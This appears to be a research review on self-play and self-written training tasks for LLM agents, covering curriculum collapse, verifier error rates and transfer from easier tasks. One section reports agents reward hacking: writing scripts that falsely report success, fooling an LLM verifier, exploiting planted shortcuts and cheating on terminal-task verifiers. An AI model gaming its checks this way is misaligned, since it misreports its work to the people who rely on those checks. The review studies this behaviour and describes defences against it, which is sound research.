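|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 18.0% | 29.8% | 41.6% |
| Original | 16.1% | 46.1% | 58.8% | 68.6% |
| Generated | 23.2% | 44.3% | 49.0% | 60.3% |
| Both | 21.8% | 48.4% | 65.3% | 73.0% |

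On AppWorld, training on generated tasks worked about as well as training on the original ones, or better. On BFCL, it scored eight to ten points lower. Combining generated and original tasks gave the best result in three of the four columns, which suggests that generated tasks help even when human-made ones are available.

The agent also improved on tasks it had rarely or never completed before. After training on generated tasks alone, the 7B agent completed 40.3% of AppWorld test tasks at least once in eight attempts, up from 5.6%. Adding AgentEvolver's two other components, which reuse past experience and score individual steps, raised the agent's average success rate from 23.2% to 32.4%.

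These are good results for long tasks, but they do not show that an agent can write its own curriculum. Qwen-Plus does not train alongside the agent, and the tasks do not adjust to the agent's success rate.

### Where self-play levels off

Acikgoz and colleagues extended Tool-R0 from three rounds to five. The smaller models improved most in the first round and peaked around the third, then stayed level or fell slightly. The 3-billion-parameter model was still improving after five rounds, although it gained only about 4.5 points in the main three-round experiment. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that small models reach the limit of their knowledge sooner.

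Self-play can also stall because the proposer keeps writing the same few kinds of problem. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a version of R-Zero for five rounds in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*. Nearly all the loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds, and standard measures of repeated wording did not detect it. After five rounds, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, barely above its 38.9% before training. The 4-billion-parameter solver improved more, from 30.1% to 38.3%.

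R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch, but the proposer can still return to old problem types in later rounds or test the same skill in different words. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this problem a diversity illusion.

In other runs, the supply of usable new tasks nearly runs out. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of short Python programs it had written. Accuracy rose quickly for 160 steps while the proposer contributed new programs. It then rose more slowly until about step 440, as the solver practised on stored programs, and stopped rising after that. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training pool.

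Relaxing the entry check, which requires a program to run and to print the same output twice, did not solve this. When Pu and colleagues began, after step 150, to admit 5% of the programs that failed the check, accuracy at step 450 was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% under the strict check. With no check, accuracy fell from about 14% before training to below 1%, whichever reward they used. They recommend occasionally adding tasks from outside the loop.

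### Keeping the proposer's tasks varied

Dineen and colleagues tried to restore variety by blocking a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch, so that it could not rely on fixed phrases. Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average from 39.4% to 43.8%. The same setting lowered the smaller solver's score from 38.3% to 36.5%, while blocking 15% raised it by one point. The share of vocabulary blocked therefore needs tuning to the model. Blocking words may also do more harm when the proposer writes tool calls or database records than when it writes mathematics problems.

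Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, instead rewards the proposer for covering neglected topics. Mishra's method, Prism, groups mathematics problems into 128 clusters and keeps a running count n of recent problems in each. It multiplies the difficulty reward by

1 + 5 × exp(−n / average n)

Prism multiplies the reward by 6 for a problem from an untouched cluster and by about 2.8 for one from a cluster with average coverage. A problem that is too easy or too hard still earns nothing. The counts carry over between rounds, so the proposer gains little by returning to clusters it has already covered heavily. Prism scored about four points higher than R-Zero on both AMC and Minerva Math. However, the clusters come from about 12,500 human-written problems, so the method still relies partly on human examples, which self-play is meant to avoid.

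### Keeping the tasks useful

Varied tasks of the right difficulty can still teach the solver nothing it needs. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a run of 200 rounds, much longer than runs in earlier work. The run started from a fixed set of 3,323 target problems in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check. The solver was a 7-billion-parameter model already trained heavily on such proofs.

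For each unsolved target problem, the proposer writes a related but simpler one. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores the new problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. One success in eight attempts gives a factor of 0.875 and four give at most 0.5, so the reward favours problems that the solver rarely completes.

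When Bailey and colleagues removed both the guide and the target problems from the proposer's input, self-play did no better than reinforcement learning on the target problems alone. The proposer still wrote many hard, solvable problems, but they did not help with the targets.

With the targets restored but no guide, the proposer eventually learned to make problems hard by making them convoluted. Over 80% of its statements ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the target problems. Even so, the guide improved the final result only modestly. Bailey and colleagues estimate from curves fitted to the runs that the solver would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution.

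An untrained proposer did not write the convoluted problems, but the solver soon learned to solve everything the proposer tended to write. This version did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than either version with a trained proposer.

The full method solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. This comparison favours self-play because it counts only targets the baseline failed to solve, and because the self-play run generated twice as many attempts. The estimated long-run solve rate is a fairer measure, and it was 7% higher with self-play.

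The solver's training algorithm can also leave the proposer with little reward. Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, which compares attempts within a group as GRPO does. The solver's answers became nearly deterministic, so it either always or never solved most problems, and the proposer earned no reward for either kind. Self-play then added almost nothing. The successful runs used an update that reinforced correct proofs only on problems with a success rate of 50% or less.

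*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward. It rewards a proposed task if training on it would change the solver's parameters in a similar direction to training on a set of reference tasks. In Lean, the references were problems the solver had already proved. The proposer also saw them as examples, so it could learn to copy them. Giving more weight to novel tasks reduced the copying. The method then matched the number of problems solved in 150 rounds with a difficulty reward, using 40% less computing time.

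### Can a model propose what it cannot conceive?

Xia and colleagues argue that self-play without outside tools is limited because a model bases its tasks on what it already knows, and these tasks rarely go beyond its current abilities. Rewarding difficulty can make some tasks more common, but it can't reinforce a kind of task that the proposer never writes. For example, a model that has never seen the water-bottle shop's limit of one return or exchange per order is unlikely to write a task that depends on it. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) similarly attributes stagnation to tasks that stop giving the model more to learn, and calls for models that grow in capacity and actively seek new information.

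The argument applies more to new kinds of task than to harder ones. A model can write a program without knowing what it will print, and running the program gives the answer. Pu and colleagues' proposer could therefore set problems that the solver could not yet solve, even though both were the same model.

AgentEvolver's explorer acts first, then writes a task from a record that contains a solution. Exploration can also supply new content for tasks, because the explorer can discover functions or rules it had not imagined by trying things out.

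If these tasks help partly by teaching the agent about a particular environment, they should help less in a different one. Zhai and colleagues' results mostly fit this. The 7B agent scored 1.2% on AppWorld after training on BFCL tasks and 23.2% after training on AppWorld tasks. The 14B agent scored 22.9% and 44.3%, respectively. Transfer in the other direction was better. The 14B agent scored only about four points lower on BFCL after training on AppWorld tasks than after training on BFCL tasks.

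Qwen-Plus did the exploring, so some of the new information may have come from Qwen-Plus rather than from exploration. The CoEvolve experiments separate these two sources better. In them, a 4-billion-parameter agent doubled its BFCL score by training on the initial tasks from an explorer of its own size. Exploration can therefore teach an agent a good deal without a stronger model, although a stronger explorer helped more.

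However, an explorer can only write tasks about what it reaches. Zhai and colleagues allow about 20 steps of exploration in AppWorld and 30 in BFCL, and they take the reference solutions from the records of that exploration. This method is unlikely to produce a task that needs 50 correct steps unless the explorer can already complete most of it.

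## Can the rewards on self-written tasks be trusted?

A generated task needs both an instruction and a verifier, and often no person has checked either. The task may be impossible, for example because it requires the agent to return an order that does not exist. The verifier may also accept a failed rollout (a false positive) or reject a successful one (a false negative).

Under GRPO, these faults do different amounts of harm. An impossible task with a correct verifier wastes rollouts but teaches the agent nothing false, because every rollout fails and all advantages are zero. A verifier that rejects every success has the same effect. If it rejects only some successes, the agent learns to avoid valid solutions. False positives are most harmful on hard tasks. If all eight rollouts in a group fail but the verifier wrongly accepts one, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of about +2.65, the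 same as it would give a real success when the other seven fail.

### A verifier that is right four times in five

WebRL judges rollouts with a trained verifier of 8 billion parameters. The verifier takes the instruction, the agent's past actions and the HTML of the final page, and outputs "YES" or "NO". It matched 79.4% of the labels Qi and colleagues gave 100 rollouts by hand, compared with 70.5% to 73.3% for three verifiers based on GPT-4.

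Suppose the verifier is wrong about 20% of successes and 20% of failures. If 5% of 1,000 rollouts truly succeed, it rewards 40 of the 50 successes and 190 of the 950 failures. Only 40 of the 230 rewards, or about 17%, are deserved. For a true success rate p, the deserved share is

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

| True success rate | Rewards per 1,000 rollouts | Share deserved |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 440 | 73% |
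| 20% | 320 | 50% |
| 5% | 230 | 17% |
| 1% | 206 | 4% |
| 0% | 200 | 0% |

A verifier can therefore be adequate on easy tasks and fail on the hard ones that a curriculum is supposed to reach.

Difficulty filters do not protect against this. With this verifier, an impossible task appears to have a success rate of 20%, and 83% of its groups of eight appear to contain both successes and failures. WebRL's critic, which screens new tasks, is trained on the same labels, so it would tend to score such a task at about 0.2, inside the accepted range of 0.05 to 0.75.

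### What the calculation assumes

The result depends on both error rates being 20%, however hard the task is and however long training lasts. Qi and colleagues report only overall agreement. On rollouts with a 40% success rate, a verifier that accepts 5% of failures and rejects 44% of successes would also be right about 79% of the time. At a true success rate of 5%, 37% of its rewards would go to actual successes, compared with 17% if both error rates were 20%.

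Undeserved rewards also do less damage if the errors are random. In the example, a success is still four times as likely to earn a reward as a failure, so over many rollouts the updates reinforce real successes more. WebRL's test score, which comes from WebArena's own grading rules, roughly doubled during reinforcement learning, so the verifier's errors did not stop the agent from improving. But on a task the agent never solves, there are no successes to reinforce, and random errors add only noise.

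Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the agent can learn to trigger them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of three sizes on medical questions, using a verifier that agreed with a panel of stronger judges 76% to 82% of the time. For all three sizes, the rate of wrongly given credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 points during training. The models wrote single answers rather than performing agent tasks.

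Error rates may also depend on task difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games with built-in ways to cheat, and most cheated more often as the games got harder. If agents in training behave similarly, the table above makes rewards on hard tasks look more reliable than they are.

### Testing a task before training on it

A program can replace a learned judge when it can read the environment's state. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) does this with copies of websites. A validation program first carries out each task to show that it is possible, then supplies the conditions that the final state must meet.

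In the Self-Challenging Agent, the model being trained writes such a program itself. Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, gave Llama-3.1-8B two roles. As the challenger, it calls the tools to find out what the environment contains, such as a customer's orders. It then writes

- an instruction for the agent;
- a checking function that decides whether the agent succeeded;
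- an example solution, which should pass;
- three failing cases, which should not.

In their prompt's example task, a customer wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one. The checking function looks up the order and compares the new item and payment method with the expected ones. One failing case exchanges the bottle for the wrong item.

A program resets the environment and runs all the code. It accepts the task only if the solution passes and every case meant to fail does fail. Otherwise, it returns the error to the challenger, which can revise the task.

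The full filter removes about 95% of tasks. When the model wrote only an instruction and a checking function, the code ran for 47.7% of tasks. Requiring a solution that passes the check reduced the share to 9.5%, and adding the failing cases reduced it to 5.2%.

One of the researchers read 50 rollouts for each version to see what each test contributes. Requiring a solution removed many impossible tasks but made false positives more common. A function that accepts everything also accepts the example solution, so this test favours lenient functions, including some that pass when the agent does nothing. After the failing cases were added, the sample contained no false positives, although 50 rollouts can't rule out a true rate of up to about 6%.

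Many false negatives remained, mostly because the instruction left out information the agent needed. A customer might ask to return "one of my latest orders" without saying which. The example solution names the right order, so running the code cannot show that the agent has no way to know which order the customer means.

### Results of the Self-Challenging Agent

The same model then attempted the tasks it had written and trained on the rollouts that its checking functions accepted. Zhou and colleagues tested the trained model on two multi-turn tool benchmarks, M³ToolEval and τ-bench, with at most 15 steps per task. The baseline, Proposer-Agent-Evaluator, also uses Llama-3.1-8B to write tasks, but the model doesn't explore first. The baseline then asks the model whether each rollout succeeded.

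| Environment | Untrained | Baseline | Self-Challenging Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| M³ToolEval, calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| M³ToolEval, web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| τ-bench, retail | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| τ-bench, airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average success rate nearly doubled, and average pass@4 rose from 27.9% to 41.3%. Web browsing accounts for more than 60% of the gain in success rate. On the airline tasks, successes rose from three to five in 120 attempts. Zhou and colleagues had already removed 40% of these tasks because an agent that did nothing would pass them.

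In another experiment, the smaller model was trained without rewards to imitate all of a 70-billion-parameter model's attempts at the generated tasks, including the failures. It scored 30.1% with the baseline's tasks and 32.2% with the Self-Challenging Agent's. The gap was almost 11 points when the model learned from its own rewarded rollouts, so much of the benefit of checking seems to come from more reliable rewards.

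Online reinforcement learning on the same kind of generated tasks raised the calculation score further, to 43.2%, but it was less stable, and one GRPO run fell to 0% without careful tuning. With PPO, Zhou and colleagues still trained a better agent on 800 tasks they had inspected by hand than on 800 tasks from the challenger.

### Deriving the outcome from written rules

Zhou and colleagues' challenger sets its own success criteria. In SENTINEL, the expected outcome must follow from the written rules that Kimi K3 quotes. A program checks that each banking quote appears word for word in the documents and that the facts the task depends on, such as a zero balance, are in the customer's records.

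The database produced by executing the correct actions becomes the standard for grading. The program also checks that the agent could obtain every identifier it needs from the records or the conversation. Finally, a reviewer with access to the full rules rejects the task if the rules allow another outcome or if the customer's script is incomplete. This review targets the incomplete instructions that Zhou and colleagues' code could not detect. However, the reviewer is a separate call to Kimi K3, which also wrote the task, so it may misread a rule the same way both times.

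In the main banking run, SENTINEL accepted 97 of 114 tasks, or 85%. This share is much higher than in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, probably largely because the writer was stronger. The checks rejected 26% of the harder variants but only 7% of the tasks based on partly solved ones. By step 45, the agent had trained on 78 generated tasks and solved 68 of them at least once. The other ten may be hard, or they may have faults that the checks missed.

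Comparing whole databases makes false positives less likely but can cause false negatives, even in tasks written by experts. Wang, Lu and colleagues replayed 2,572 failed rollouts from the original banking benchmark and found tasks that correct agents could not pass. On eight of the 97 tasks, the tool for closing an account saved an optional reason as free text. The reference actions gave no reason, so an agent that gave one failed. Other correct runs failed because the agent wrote the time in a different format.

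### How well do models write verifiers?

Current models are unreliable at writing verifiers when they have no solution to work from. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environments of 222 agent tasks and asked them to write a verifier for each task. It then tested the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat.

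The models' verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. They accepted the smallest share of valid solutions, 28% on average, when they had to judge a sequence of interactions or the resulting state of the environment, as they would on most long agent tasks.

GPT-6 Astra was the verifier with the best overall score, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. At these rates, if 40% of solutions were valid, 89% of rewards would go to valid solutions. On harder tasks, if only 5% were valid, that share would fall to 40%, so most rewards would be undeserved.

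Most of the wrongly rejected solutions came from tasks whose verifier rejected every solution. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless look-up. Its verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that look-up. The model's own test solution did not use it, so the test did not reveal the mistake.

One advantage of writing the task, solution and verifier together is that a known valid solution would expose many of these verifiers. But a single solution cannot show whether the verifier accepts other valid ones. Yin and colleagues recommend testing both. Tool-R0's check can also fail. It keeps tasks where the solver's answers agree with the proposer's, but both start as the same model, so they can make the same mistake.

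### Tasks that nobody can yet solve

Requiring a known solution excludes impossible tasks, but also possible ones that nobody can solve yet. If the solution comes from a rollout, the task can be no harder than something an agent has already done. SENTINEL does not have this limit, because Kimi K3 can write tasks that it fails as an agent. Before training, Kimi K3 wrote 932 banking tasks and failed 197 of them on every attempt, even with hints about the rules. Some of these may be faulty, but others may be valid tasks that a filter based on successful attempts would discard.

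*CrossEnv* (2026) uses such a filter for tasks that span several environments. It replays a reference solution, then keeps the task only if agents succeed in at least two of five attempts. A valid task with a 50% success rate passes the second test 81% of the time, but one with a 10% success rate passes only 8% of the time. The pipeline in *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) also removes some coding tasks that no attempt solved. According to the report, measured difficulty depends on which agents made the attempts and how much computation they had.

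Filtering may also reduce the variety of tasks written by a weak model. Zhou and colleagues reported that after filtering, the solutions to Llama-3.1-8B's tasks were more uniform in length, while tasks from the 70-billion-parameter model kept most of their original spread.

Some verifiers don't need a known solution. A proof checker, for instance, can determine whether a proof is valid even if nobody has proved the statement before. Customer-service tasks have no comparable general checker, so their writers must establish the correct outcome in advance.

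### How agents and proposers exploit weak checks

The model that writes a task can also take shortcuts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that built coding environments and their graders. In early runs, it often wrote a script that reported success, because this was much easier than running real tests. Agents also got around simple checks on the script's text. A stricter check requires real test assertions whose results differ between the original and the changed code.

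In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer gets no reward for a task whose completion cannot be verified. This removes one incentive to propose bad tasks, but a proposer can still exploit its reward with tasks that pass every check. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable proposer could keep the solver's success rate around 20%, where the proposer's reward is highest, with tasks that teach the solver nothing useful.

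Pu and colleagues measured how far reward can diverge from accuracy in self-play. In one version, they rewarded the solver when its answers agreed, whether or not they were correct. Without a check on the proposed programs, the answers agreed almost perfectly after about 200 steps while accuracy collapsed. With the check, this reward worked almost as well as one based on the true output. Each task had a single answer, so agreement was easy to measure.

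*Gaia2* (2026) describes a multi-step agent trained on search tasks with a verifier that relied partly on a language model. The agent learned to write outputs that made this model accept wrong results. Adding a check on output style stopped the exploit. The tasks came from a benchmark, which suggests that human-designed verifiers need the same kind of testing as verifiers for self-written tasks.

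Models that have finished training also exploit weak verifiers. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven leading agents worked on synthetic machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. Because the shortcuts were planted, the figure does not show how often agents cheat on ordinary generated tasks.

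Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, looked for flaws that nobody had planted. They asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 terminal tasks from five sets, and the models succeeded on 22%. They then built an automatic repair loop in which one agent searches for exploits and another fixes the verifier. After each fix, the verifier must still accept known legitimate solutions, which guards against the excessive strictness that Yin and colleagues found.

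The repairs helped considerably. Afterward, Claude Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to exploit 201 of the 295 tasks it had exploited before. On 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, legitimate success rates changed by no more than about two percentage points. But when Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, it still cheated successfully in 63% of attempts on these tasks, down from 99%.

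## Do easier tasks help an agent solve a task it has never solved?

Even with a perfect verifier, easier tasks can help an agent solve a never-solved task only if what it learns on them transfers. Results are mixed on how often that happens. Training on easier graph puzzles enabled one small model to solve a puzzle it had always failed, while training on easier mathematics problems hindered another model on hard ones. In nearly all of these experiments, the model writes a single response rather than acting in an environment.

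### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh chose a puzzle based on a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model receives a list of connections, the centre of the star and the end point of one branch, and must write out the path between the two points. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model never produced a correct path.

They trained it on this puzzle with four methods:

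- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation;
- VinePPO, which values each step by making extra attempts from that point;
- Rewarding Progress, which values steps in a similar way but uses attempts by a different model, called the prover;
- best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which rewards at least one success in several attempts, to encourage variety.

All four methods stayed at a success rate of zero, although VinePPO and Rewarding Progress ran for about five times as long as the other two. All four worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

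Using a capable prover did not make Rewarding Progress work. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that solved the target puzzle about 65% and 85% of the time, so many steps now received a non-zero score. The model's responses still often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect the provers behaved too differently from the model for their scores to be useful.

They then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data, making half of the puzzles graphs with five branches of five nodes. With this mixture, the model learned to solve the ten-branch target. The 65% prover had trained only on the five-branch graphs and the 85% prover on the equal mixture, so most of the ability transferred from the easier puzzles, before any practice on the target.

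Two other sets of easier graphs did not help, and the model's written reasoning suggests why.

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Strategy that solves them | Target solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | Follow a branch to its end, go back, try the next | Yes |
| Two branches of five nodes | Check two branches, then answer | No |
| Five branches of two nodes | Look up one connection in the list | No |

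With the two-branch graphs, the model often explored only two branches of the ten-branch graph too. With the two-node paths, it never learned to go back after reaching a dead end. In both cases it solved the easier half of the training set and failed the harder half, so its average reward stalled at about 0.5.

The explanation for the two-branch graphs seems incomplete. If a model followed two of ten branches without error, it would find the right one a fifth of the time, often enough for Dr. GRPO to learn from. The model presumably also made mistakes on the longer branches.

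Prakash and Buvanesh think easier puzzles help by making the search smaller. Once the model can follow a branch reliably, it has to find the right sequence of a few such moves instead of the right sequence of individual tokens. It is hard to know in advance which puzzles will teach the right moves, so they also tried mixing all three easier sets with the target. This also worked, and they recommend it as a practical rule. They tested it with one small model on one kind of puzzle, which a program can generate at any difficulty.

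### Mathematics problems that did better alone

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in mathematics. The researchers selected 256 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts, then trained the model on these alone or together with problems it solved about 30% of the time. In the table, the AIME and HMMT columns give single-attempt success rates on two 2025 mathematics competitions.

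| Training problems | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

Adding easy problems improved the competition scores but lowered success on the hard problems. The run trained on the mixture progressed faster on the hard problems at first, then levelled off below the run trained on the hard problems alone. Adding problems that the model already solved 60% of the time did more harm than adding those it solved 30% of the time.

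Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a term from earlier reinforcement learning research for the tendency of training to further improve performance on problems that already give reward, at the expense of those that don't yet. At the starting success rates, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures about 94% of the time on an easy problem and less than 5% of the time on a typical hard one. Nearly all the early updates therefore come from easy problems. These updates reinforce whatever works on easy problems, and because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, they also change how it approaches the hard ones. An approach that a hard problem needs can become less likely before the model has ever succeeded with it.

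Some of the loss could simply be due to fewer rollouts on the hard problems. If every run used the same total number of rollouts, adding 1,000 easy problems would have left only a fifth of them for the hard ones.

A smaller experiment used only two problems, one easy and one hard. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it earned no reward until it succeeded once by chance, after which it learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem slowed learning considerably. A related easy problem, which the model solved about as often as the unrelated one, did much less harm, but it is unclear whether it helped. Qu and colleagues write in their main text that it slightly sped up learning, but in a figure caption they write that the model needed many more steps with it than with the hard problem alone. They measured relatedness by how similar the two problems' texts were, which does not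 guarantee that the solutions use the same method.

Before training, the model's fresh attempts at the hard problems succeeded 0.57% of the time, or about once in 175 attempts. A problem with a 0.5% success rate has a 53% chance of passing a filter that keeps only problems the model fails in all 128 attempts. The model could therefore find some first successes without help from easier problems, unlike the model in the graph experiment.

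### Showing the model the start of a solution

Qu and colleagues' method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), makes hard problems easier by including the beginning of a known solution in the prompt, instead of adding different problems. It tries several evenly spaced cut-off points in the solution and chooses the shortest opening from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, it uses a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on equal numbers of problems with and without this guidance. The results below are from tests without guidance.

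| Training problems | Hard problems, one attempt: without POPE | With POPE | Pass@16: without POPE | With POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 36.4% |

POPE helped modestly when the model trained only on hard problems, and it removed most of the damage from adding easy ones. With 1,000 easy problems added, POPE also kept the AIME competition score at 62.0% and raised the HMMT competition score from 37.0% to 40.5%.

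Qu and colleagues explain the transfer to unguided problems by suggesting that guidance starts the model from a point where it can sometimes succeed, so it learns to finish from there. On an unguided problem, it then only has to reach a similar point by itself. This should be easier if the model often revisits the given steps during its guided attempts, because it also practises the earlier part of the solution.

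They tested this by telling the model not to repeat or refer to the given steps. The model solved more of the guided problems but fewer of the unguided ones, which fits their explanation.

Training the model to imitate the known solutions worked much worse. Its success rate on the hard problems was 2.0% after imitating full solutions and 5.1% after imitating the given opening followed by its own successful ending. Qu and colleagues think human solutions differ too much from the way the model reasons. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) describes another way around this difference, which is to combine expert solutions with the model's own reasoning before reinforcement learning begins.

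### Easier versions of the same problem

The easy problems that held back Qu and colleagues' model were not deliberately related to the hard ones. Several other methods derive the easier problem from the hard one, so that both need some of the same steps.

In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) first checked whether an easier problem contains what the model is missing. They took 98 mathematics problems that the open model gpt-oss-120b had failed in every attempt, without running out of space to answer. For each one, they prepared a simpler problem that used some of the same steps, checked that it did not give away the original solution, and put it in the prompt with a worked solution. Without further training, the model then solved 78 of the 98 original problems at least once, with an average success rate of 46.9%.

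MagicBeanStalk creates training problems by having stronger models split a hard problem into simpler ones, and split those again where possible. It keeps a split only if seeing the simpler problems helps a model solve the original. It then writes harder variants of the simplest problems and combines them, level by level, into new problems. The new problems enter training if gpt-oss-120b solves them in one to seven of eight attempts.

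Lu and colleagues tested the trained model on about 1,250 of the original problems, all of which gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times before training. The table shows the share of these problems that the trained model solved at least once in eight new attempts, and its average score on eight other mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Original hard problems | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 61.2% |
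| Variants written directly from the hard problems | 23.2% | 66.8% |
| MagicBeanStalk | 25.0% | 69.8% |

The untrained model reached 9.5% just by trying again, so training on related problems added 14 to 16 points. The elaborate splitting added less than two points on the original problems, but more on the other benchmarks.

Part of the gain may come from the model learning to answer more briefly. Lu and colleagues trained and tested it with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and some problems were hard only because the model could not finish within that limit. When they doubled the limit, the trained model's lead over the untrained model on the eight benchmarks fell from 8.3 points to 1.5. On a separate set of 47 much harder competition problems, the lead stayed at about 11 points, so shorter answers can't explain the whole gain.

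Changing the form of the answer can also make a problem easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites problems that a model has failed 64 times in easier formats, such as multiple choice. The model solved more of the rewritten problems, and after training on its correct responses, it also did better on the original versions. The mathematics is the same in both formats, although multiple choice makes it easier to guess correctly.

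### Chains of programming problems

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, compared stepping stones with a strong alternative. They had a language model write a medium and an easy version of each of a set of hard programming problems, which gave 1,012 chains of three. In one chain, the easy problem is to find the angle between two compass bearings, the medium one is to find the smallest sector that covers a list of bearings, and the hard one is to find such a sector at every node of a map, based on the node's outgoing connections.

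The comparison set also had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems, matched to the chains in difficulty, but its problems were not linked. Any advantage of the chains should therefore come from the links between their problems. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the chains solved more of the medium and hard training problems, but the differences on separate coding and mathematics benchmarks were marginal. The unlinked problems may have had an advantage on those benchmarks because they covered more varied topics.

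This experiment provides less evidence about never-solved tasks than the others. Sancaktar and colleagues measured difficulty by how often a different, much larger model solved each problem, so the trained model may already have been able to solve some of the hard problems. Training only on hard problems was slow because rewards were rare. Training only on medium problems gave the best balance of speed and benchmark results, which is consistent with difficulty filters that prefer problems with middling success rates.

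### Rewarding a teacher for the student's progress

In the previous experiments, humans or stronger models supplied the easier problems. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can write its own. Its method, SOAR, uses two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, a teacher that writes problems and a student that trains on them. SOAR rewards the teacher when the student gets better at real problems that the original model had failed 128 times, rather than for the difficulty of the teacher's problems.

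In each round, the teacher writes sets of 64 problems with answers. For every set, four copies of the student train on it for ten updates, then attempt a sample of the real hard problems. The teacher's reward is the average improvement in their success rate. When the improvement is large enough over several rounds, one of these trained students becomes the new starting point, and later problems have to improve it further. The teacher never sees the hard problems, and its only information about them is this reward.

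Sundaram and colleagues then trained fresh students on the problem sets that had led to a new starting point, together with hard problems, and tested them on hard problems not used in training. The table shows pass@32 for two sets of competition problems, MATH and HARP.

| Training problems | Hard MATH | Hard HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Hard, plus problems from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% |
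| Hard, plus problems from SOAR | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Hard, plus 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Hard, plus all 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0% | 16.2% |

The model's own problems produced roughly twice the gain of a difficulty reward on MATH, and more than twice on HARP. Instead making four times as many attempts at each hard problem reached only 12.4% on MATH. Single-attempt success on MATH remained low, at 1.7% with SOAR and 0.5% with training on hard problems alone. Results also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points for SOAR's pass@32 on MATH.

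Rewarding teachers only for difficulty narrowed the range of problems they wrote. By one measure of variety, a set of problems from the untrained teacher covered about 35 distinct ideas. Training with SOAR's reward kept this number at 32 to 35, while training with the difficulty reward reduced it to 11. One of the three teachers rewarded for difficulty wrote problems that produced little or no progress on any of the hard sets.

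Only 33% of the problems from SOAR had a fully correct answer, and 63% were well posed. The teacher rewarded for difficulty gave correct answers more often (55%), yet its problems helped less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers when a model is stuck. Incorrect answers may also do little harm here because the students also train on real problems with correct answers.

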